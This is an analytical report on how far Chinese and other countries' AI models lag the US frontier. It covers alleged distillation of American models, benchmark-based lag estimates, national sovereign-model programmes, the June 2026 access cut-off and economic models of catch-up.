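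The White House's science office made the same accusation on 23 April, in a memorandum describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to the October report *Minding the Gap* by the American think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The total covers Anthropic's disclosures up to June, when the company added Alibaba to the list with 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic published much larger numbers in September.

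| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

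The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, for each exchange in the February allegations. On that assumption, the September total would be between 1.9 trillion and 4.7 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens.

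The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit, because they served different purposes. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as their own models' work.

AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised the general charge in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters's questions about its research, and Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about their delays in November.

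Distillation is not illegal in itself. The American companies are complaining about false identities, broken contracts and the scale of the copying. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Western developers do something similar when they pay human experts to write down their reasoning. However, those experts have agreed to sell their reasoning.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

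Estimates of distillation's contribution differ widely, and many come from people with an interest in the answer. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports the most specific estimate. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. If six months corresponds to 12 and nine to 18, his estimate implies that distillation has saved Chinese developers six to nine months. Anthropic sells a competing product and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it benefits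 if people believe the effect is large.

Epoch AI guessed from limited evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The formula that converts a compute shortage into a lag allows a comparison with Chhabra's estimate that distillation saves six to nine months. If effective compute grows 7.1-fold a year, that saving is equivalent to having 2.7 to 4.3 times as much compute. Chhabra's estimate is therefore plausible, though the growth rate is uncertain.

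The same formula suggests a smaller effect. It gives a 12-month lag for China, but the measured lag is seven months, and a saving of a little over twofold would explain the whole difference. Distillation is only one possible source of that saving, because Chinese developers can also put a larger share of their chips into training.

Most of the narrowing in the American lead over China came before the distillation campaigns that Anthropic counted in 2026. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's capability index shows the lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then growing to about nine by November 2025. Earlier distillation may have contributed to the narrowing, as OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025. SCSP warns that these scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

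Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the best evidence that Chinese developers can do much of the work themselves. Lambert thought distillation had played at most a relatively small part in it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena ranking, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by copying. But the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on its outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

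Some of the sceptical judgements came before the largest allegations. In February Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made that many about every four hours in July. The favourable verdict on K3 also came two months before Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

CNAS argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on distillation if it weren't worth the money. That is persuasive, but distillation could be worth the money without being essential, perhaps because answers from an American model are cheaper than answers from Chinese experts.

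A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, the results might not apply to the next generation of models. On present evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months, but they still need skilled researchers and a lot of compute to build a strong model in the first place.

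### Does blocking work?

If distillation matters, blocking it should slow followers down. American companies have tried to block it by closing suspicious accounts, checking identities and showing customers less of their models' reasoning.

The clearest sign of an effect is a delay at Z.AI, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. The same person said that America's new limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

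This is weak evidence on its own. The claim rests on one anonymous source, who named safeguards as only part of the cause, and AI developers often miss their own deadlines. GLM-5.5 is also a much harder project than its predecessors. It has about 3 trillion parameters, while GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in its place, has 750 billion. Z.AI says a new design lets the smaller model perform like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the company can still make progress while the larger model is delayed.

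Safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company, but the company adapted. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot began to use Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Anthropic saw Zhipu make a similar switch after safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model frustrated its attempts to copy cybersecurity skills. Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that it considered less well protected.

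A single company can protect its own model from distillation, but followers will move to the least protected model that is good enough. Blocking would slow them much more if every leading developer did it equally well. Even then, a follower could learn from another follower's model and keep using answers it had already collected.

These restrictions also affect middle powers. A government-backed developer in Europe or Asia can hardly hide its identity behind false accounts, and trying would risk its country's access to the best models. It can ask permission to train on a closed model's outputs, or it can learn from open models whose licences allow it. The closed model would be a better teacher, but a leading company has little reason to help a future competitor.

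## How far China and the national model programmes have got

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from just over one month to about nine, mainly because analysts used different tests on different dates. Other countries are further behind, and there is less evidence about them. France's Mistral, which has the clearest independent score, was more than a year behind in April 2026. Several other countries' models started from weights published by an American or Chinese company.

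### How test scores become months

Epoch AI calculates China's lag for each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model released by that day, finds the last time the leading American model scored no higher, and measures the time since then. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That 14-month lag was the longest in the series. The shortest was four months, and the average through 2025 was seven.

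Under this method, the lag grows by a day for every day that China releases nothing better. In July 2025 a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series scored 145.3. No Chinese model had clearly beaten it by mid-December, so the lag grew for almost five months. An estimate made the day after a big Chinese release will look much better for China than one made the day before.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Its method comes from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

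P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point lead makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times DeepSeek V4's, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI calculates the lag in months by comparing release dates. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

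The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 varies widely by test, which the overall score does not show. Both models solved 96% of one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China, so the US government has an interest in the result. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the scores, which made it harder to favour one side.

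In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber skills it lagged by only four months. But it scored 42% on PortBench, about half the 80% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Why a gap of 2.7% says little

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compares the United States and China by user ratings on Arena. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%.

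A percentage of an Arena rating has no clear meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, users' preferences would be the same and the gap would still be about 40 points, but it would fall to 1.6% as a percentage of the rating. A more useful figure is that users would prefer Claude's answer about 56 times in 100. The best American model had the same advantage in late November.

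Percentage gaps in test scores can also be misleading. No model can score more than 100%, so the gap on an easy test shrinks as both sides approach the maximum, even if the leader is pulling away on harder work. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put China's shortfall at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

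The lag also depends on the skill. scaling01 found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and ahead of every American model in web page design. But it was far behind in attacking a simulated company network in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

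### Tuned tests and unreleased models

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests by training it on similar tasks, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. Either makes the lag look shorter than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about level with two-month-old American models. CAISI's eight-month estimate was based partly on tests that DeepSeek could not have seen.

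*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may measure skills these models lack, so the wider gap does not prove that anyone cheated.

Unreleased American models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The general public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. If a Chinese developer reaches that level, measuring its lag from Fable 5's release instead of from 24 February will make the lag look three and a half months too short.

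This bias did not affect the estimates for Kimi K3, which was too weak for Mythos to matter in the comparison. Chinese developers also use their models before release, so the size of the bias depends on how much longer American companies wait. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

A government planning its defences may find it more useful to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 extended the trends in Epoch AI's scores and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 8.5 to 11 months after its announcement. This forecast assumes that recent trends continue.

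### The latest estimate

| Source | Date | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best at each date | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

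The two estimates for Kimi K3 use the same date but different indexes. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. scaling01 considers this index a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard tests, and Kimi K3 did badly on difficult mathematics.

In September 2026, the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling America's lead "narrow and fragile". By late November, the outlook for China was worse. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put China's lag at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and the American crackdown on distillation.

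Two rough calculations also give a lag of about nine months. An American model passed Kimi K3's score in early March 2026, and Kimi K3 was still the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena in late November. If it was also still China's best on Epoch AI's index, the lag had grown to almost nine months by then. The second calculation compares scores. Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 points a year, the 10.5-point difference represents nine months of progress.

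Both calculations depend on one preliminary score, and a newer Chinese model may do better. Still, they suggest that the lags reported in July were very short in large part because Kimi K3 had just come out and some American models were late.

### What the national programmes have produced

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China built all fifty top-ranked models in a 2026 index of sovereign AI. Among other governments' programmes, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the disclosed money. About 70% of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually American.

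**France.** Mistral is a private company, but French leaders treat it as a national asset. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and trained its Large 3 model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Its Medium 3.5 model scored 142.5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Under Epoch AI's own rule, Medium 3.5 lagged American models by about 13 months, rather than 16 to 19.5, because OpenAI's o1 scored within a point of it and no American model was clearly better until March 2025.

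Mistral may also be losing ground. An earlier model, Medium 3, scored 134.9 in May 2025, and its successor scored fewer than eight points higher almost a year later, while the frontier rose by about 14. But Epoch AI puts Medium 3's score anywhere between 125 and 136.5, and if it was 125, Mistral improved faster than the leaders.

**South Korea.** In August 2025 the government promised about 530 billion won ($390 million) to five teams competing to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. Each team had to train its own weights and aim for 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. In the first round, in January 2026, the judges eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model reused a Qwen component for processing images, and NC AI because it scored too low.

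LG's K-EXAONE won the round. It scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best American models scored about 50. SK Telecom, which also advanced, used at most 1,536 chips to pretrain its A.X K1. The competition has produced several original models for less than the cost of one frontier training run, but the best of them fell well short of the target.

The **United Arab Emirates** has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, mostly in things other than models. Its best-known model, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023. A state research institute trained it from scratch on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That was less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier and was more capable. The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has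 34 billion parameters.

An Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 released K2 Think in September 2025, building it from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Its developers said it rivalled much larger models at reasoning. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that some of the test questions had appeared in its training data, and that it did not match the best open models of similar size in a fairer comparison. In January 2026 the university released a second version built on its own base model.

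**India.** The government's AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion. It gave Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s. Sarvam's first large model, released in May 2025, was adapted from a Mistral model. In early 2026 the company released a 105-billion-parameter model that it had pretrained itself. Woodward and Rogoyski say India is aiming for AI that is useful in local languages, health and education, so its distance from the frontier is a poor measure of success.

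**Japan.** The government has subsidised compute for several developers. One of them, Preferred Networks, trained the 100-billion-parameter PLaMo-100B from scratch. In October 2024 it reported results competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks, 19 months after GPT-4 came out. Preferred Networks ran these tests itself, in the language where it had the greatest advantage. SoftBank, Sony and Honda support a newer national project.

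**Saudi Arabia.** The state-backed company Humain plans to spend over $100 billion, mainly on data centres, and has American permission to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Its Arabic models started from Llama 2, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, when it was already weaker than GPT-4. A national AI budget can therefore be very large without producing a competitive model.

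| Country and model | Chips | Starting point | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 3,000 H200s (for Large 3) | Mistral's own weights | 142.5 on Epoch AI's index, 13 to 19.5 months behind |
| South Korea, K-EXAONE | up to 1,536 (for A.X K1) | From scratch | 32 on Artificial Analysis's index; leaders about 50 |
| UAE, Falcon 180B | up to 4,096 A100s | From scratch | Below GPT-4, six months later |
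| UAE, K2 Think | – | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Below the best open models of its size |
| India, Sarvam 105B | 4,096 H100s | From scratch | – |
| Japan, PLaMo-100B | – | From scratch | Near GPT-4 in Japanese, 19 months later (own tests) |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain's Arabic models | licence for 35,000 | Meta's Llama 2 | – |

These results come from different tests and years, so they can't be used to rank the countries. They show that many governments and companies can now train a model from scratch. None of these models matched the frontier when released.

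### The access cut-off of June 2026

Instead of building their own models, governments could buy access to American ones. This seemed to be getting easier in early June 2026, when Anthropic had just extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Then the Commerce Department's order of 12 June made Anthropic switch off Mythos and Fable.

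The order was a new use of export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers who said that the United States had previously enforced them only against shipments of chips or transfers of model weights, not against access to a running model. The government published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Companies that used the models through a large cloud provider also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of which firm ran the servers. A country that hosts an American data centre can therefore still lose access to the model that runs in it.

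Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The government also temporarily held back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, then lifted the restrictions on both companies.

The cut-off lasted less than three weeks for Fable, but it changed what governments had to plan for. They can rely less on a supplier's promise of service once the supplier's own government has overridden it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although most European countries were American allies.

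Governments differ in how they want to respond to the AI version of this problem. Winter-Levy wrote in October that some want sovereign models and some want to pool their resources. Others hope to control something the AI industry needs, or to gain more than their rivals by adopting AI faster. Many have done nothing serious yet. The United Arab Emirates had already chosen to stay close to the supplier, and it accepted American limits on its cooperation with China to do so.

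Access can also serve as a reward. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that the US Treasury secretary used a visit to Japan to announce that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos.

### Is a sovereign model worth building?

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for building a sovereign model, although its author worked on the British government taskforce that rejected the idea of a "BritGPT". It accepts that middle powers should get frontier AI from the United States when they can, and that their own models would not compete with it. It argues that a sovereign model would be a fallback that no foreign government could switch off. The model would also strengthen a country's position in negotiations, because the country could refuse a bad offer and use its own model, if that model were tolerable.

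The essay's second argument is about "dynamic comparative advantage", the idea that a country can create strengths by investing in them. It cites the World Bank's advice against Korean steel as an example of experts treating a country's current weaknesses as permanent. On this view, even a mediocre first model is useful if making it trains the people who will build a better one.

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that middle powers should not build their own models because they have too little energy, compute, talent and venture capital, and competition for compute and talent is fiercer than ever. Leicht recommends that they buy enough chips to run essential services at home and invest the rest in industries that are bottlenecks on what AI can achieve, such as chip-making equipment, robotics and automated factories.

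The reasoning is that AI multiplies the value of existing industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of industrial capacity, an ally has 30, and AI doubles the output of both. Together they would produce 260 units. To produce as much alone, the United States would need AI that multiplied its output by 2.6. The ally therefore has something to trade for access to the best models, and its factories would still be useful if AI progress disappoints.

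This strategy depends on the United States keeping its side of the bargain. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a middle power can use a chokepoint as leverage only if it can withstand American retaliation, and that few could. Winter-Levy, by contrast, considers such leverage valuable in almost every future, especially if AI advances quickly and only a few companies have the best systems.

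Another defence of sovereign models is that the frontier is the wrong standard for judging them. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, rate a model by a weighted average of capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements. In their example, a regulated European bank gives trust a weight of 0.35 and local compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley startup gives capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30. The other weights and all the model scores below are invented to show how the method works.

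| | Capability | Trust | Affordability | Local compliance | Bank's total | Startup's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's weights | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | | |
| Startup's weights | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Foreign frontier model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Local model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The bank prefers the weaker local model and the startup prefers the frontier one. But different weightings could reverse either result, and Baciak and colleagues leave measuring them to future work. A foreign open-weight model running on the bank's own computers might suit it equally well. The method therefore supports running models domestically more strongly than training them domestically.

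Open-weight Chinese models also weaken the argument for building a sovereign model as a fallback. A government that lost access to American models could run open weights it had already downloaded. Kimi K3 scored 13 points higher than Mistral Medium 3.5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about 11 months of frontier progress. A sovereign model is the better fallback only if a government cannot trust a Chinese one, as in defence or intelligence, or if developers stop releasing strong open-weight models.

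Woodward and Rogoyski warn that for states with little existing capability, building their own models would take money from investments that do more for their security. They recommend domestic computers that can run open or licensed models, and people who can test and adapt those models. Leicht gives similar advice. The main disagreement is about countries such as France, South Korea and Japan, which already have capable developers and could afford a few hundred million dollars for pretraining.

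For those countries, much depends on whether early models lead to better ones. There is some evidence of learning. Sarvam went from adapting a French model to pretraining its own in less than a year, and K2 Think's developers also replaced the borrowed model they had built on. But the leaders were improving at the same time, and Mistral's scores suggest that experience does not always shorten the lag. South Korea's competition could be a better test, because the judges plan to score the surviving teams about every six months. If the teams are learning faster than the leaders, their lag should shrink from one round to the next.

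## Can a follower pass the leader?

The lags measured so far come from years when the American companies were mostly advancing quickly, so they don't show what would happen if those companies slowed down or a new approach appeared. To answer that, it helps to separate what a follower achieves through its own research from what it learns from the leader, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

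### How long a leader can stop and stay ahead

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes this separation in a model of two rival countries. The leader is ahead by a capability gap G. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

This closely resembles the learning equation for a follower that also makes its own inventions. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

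dG/dt = −a − δG

From a starting gap G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero. Solving for that date gives the catch-up time T*:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace was advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

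T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

This is always greater than one, so a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower slows down as it closes the gap because it has less left to copy.

Gan's main case has a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. If the gap starts at 100 units, δ is about 13% a month and a is 3.4 units.

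| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 13 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

The follower closes two-fifths of the gap in the first three months but only an eighth of it in the last three.

Nobody has measured these quantities. The lag and the catch-up time are judgements from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 80% is calculated from them. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lag were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

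Gan's full version also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and that better AI makes research faster. Fitting the same lag and catch-up time gives a δ of 10.6% a month and an initial diffusion share of 81%. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, a pace the leader could reach with 1.7% of its compute.

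That looks too low for China, which has about a seventh of America's compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The Chinese company's own research would then run at 53% of the American pace. Gan also models stronger followers with the same six-month lag. A follower at 42% of the leader's pace catches up in 7.6 months, and one at 71%, which needs no diffusion to keep up, catches up in six. On Parrack's figures, if the American frontier halted, it might therefore stay ahead for six to eight months instead of twelve. Compute is only one input to research, so this is a rough check on the model, but it suggests that the main case overstates how long the leader would stay ahead.

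### The overtaking rule

Now let the leader keep moving at a steady speed v. The gap changes by

dG/dt = v − a − δG

and settles where the right-hand side is zero, at G = (v − a)/δ. If v is at least as large as a, the gap never closes. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually passes. Diffusion therefore affects how close the follower gets, but only its own research can take it into the lead. The example above gives these results:

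| Leader's monthly progress | Where the gap settles | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 (double speed) | 226 | 6.8 months |
| 16.7 (full speed) | 100 | 6 months |
| 8.3 (half speed) | 37 | 4.5 months |
| 2.0 | – | Follower passes after about 18 months |

A leader moving at half speed stays ahead, but if it later stopped completely, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of twelve.

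Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. In this model, leaks make the follower faster, but the gap still more than doubles when the leader doubles its speed. The lag in months hardly changes, which may be why the leader's effort can look futile to someone who looks only at the lag.

A follower that passes a halted leader may not stay ahead, because it no longer has anyone to learn from. In Gan's full version, a follower that keeps working overtakes a leader that stops for three years. The leader then restarts with three more years of accumulated chips, and less than four months later it is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. This result depends on how slow the follower's own research is, and it would be less favorable to the leader with Parrack's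 numbers.

### The lag that would exist if the leader slowed

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) argues that people debating a slowdown of American AI should ask how large China's gap with America would be if America slowed. It divides China's capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from America, and the use of American models to help with the work.

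The two parts only roughly match the two terms in Gan's equation. Distillation yields less as the gap closes, because a follower can learn little more from a teacher model that has stopped improving. Smuggled chips and researchers who have already come home remain useful whatever American developers do, so they belong with the follower's own research.

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too. If American companies build weaker models, Chinese companies have weaker models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown, which nobody has measured well.

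*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the same group, proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. By its rough estimate, a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly) by a year. Gan assumes that a leader at full speed spends half its compute on such research. In his main case, where the follower is weak, the leader could cut that share to under 1% and never lose the lead. If the follower had 1/3.5 of the leader's compute and also spent half of it on research, the leader would need to spend about 14% to stay ahead. A 15% cap would therefore keep the leader comfortably ahead in the first case but only just ahead in the second.

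A government can also slow the follower. In Gan's full version, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to restrict. Anthropic, which campaigns for such restrictions, has argued that acting against both chip smuggling and distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the simple model, a leader at full speed would need to cut diffusion by half to double its lead to 12 months, and by three-quarters to reach 24. The lead would grow gradually, from six months to only about nine in the first year after diffusion halved.

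### Are AI's leaders slow to adopt new approaches?

A follower can try to meet the conditions for overtaking that the economic models suggest, instead of waiting for the leader to slow down. The first condition is capable engineers, and China's are good enough to reproduce a major advance within months. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first two reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

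Reasoning models also show that the leader need not be slow, since OpenAI was already ahead when it introduced them. Some of its American rivals were no faster than DeepSeek. In Epoch AI's data, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini appears one day after R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears five weeks after R1. R1 scored 139.7 on the capability index, three points below the full version of o1 from the month before. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini passed R1 eleven days later. DeepSeek thus had a reasoning model before Anthropic, a leading American company, but did not put China in the lead.

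In Epoch AI's index, the overall lead has not changed hands since early 2025, although Chinese models have sometimes come first on particular skills. But Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, wrote in April 2026 that the lead had changed hands more than once in that time.

The American companies had less reason to wait than the firms in the economic model of leapfrogging. A large AI company can keep much of what it learns secret, at least for a while, and can afford to try several approaches at once. There are also three leading companies, and if each independently had an even chance of ignoring a promising approach, all three would ignore it only one time in eight.

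Individual companies sometimes fail to exploit their own inventions. Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, which Google developed and published in 2017 and OpenAI then used to overtake Google. But OpenAI was another American company with access to the same chips and many of the same researchers. A foreign follower would have had to bet on the transformer without those advantages.

### Do old experience and old chips lose value?

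Reasoning models met one of the conditions for overtaking, because they led to large gains. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. But reasoning models did not make the leaders' experience obsolete, because developers build them by training an existing base model further, which made good pretraining more useful. DeepSeek started R1 from V3, which had cost about nineteen times as much to train as the further training that produced R1.

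Such breaks are also rare. scaling01 counts one or two in about five years. The first was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and the possible second was the arrival of agentic models, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in November 2025. American models led before and after both.

Old equipment also does little to hold leaders back. AI companies buy chips so quickly that most of their chips are new. If a company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. The chips also work for many methods, so those used to pretrain a model can run reinforcement learning the next day.

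The follower may have to use old chips. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, partly because hardware improves. A country that cannot buy the new hardware gets only part of that saving, and CNAS expected such a country to be priced out of frontier AI quickly.

### Cheap labour, cheap energy and pooled chips

In the leapfrogging model, low wages let the follower sell an inferior product while it learns. Wages are too small a part of the cost of frontier AI for this to work. Halving the pay of 200 researchers who earn an American junior salary would save $35 million a year, at most 2% of the estimated cost of one frontier training run in late 2026.

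Cheap electricity does not save much more. The largest data centre has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and uses almost a gigawatt, or about 0.9 kilowatts per H100. At an assumed price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, power for one H100 costs about seven cents an hour, while renting the chip costs about $2. Free electricity would cut the rental cost by less than 4%.

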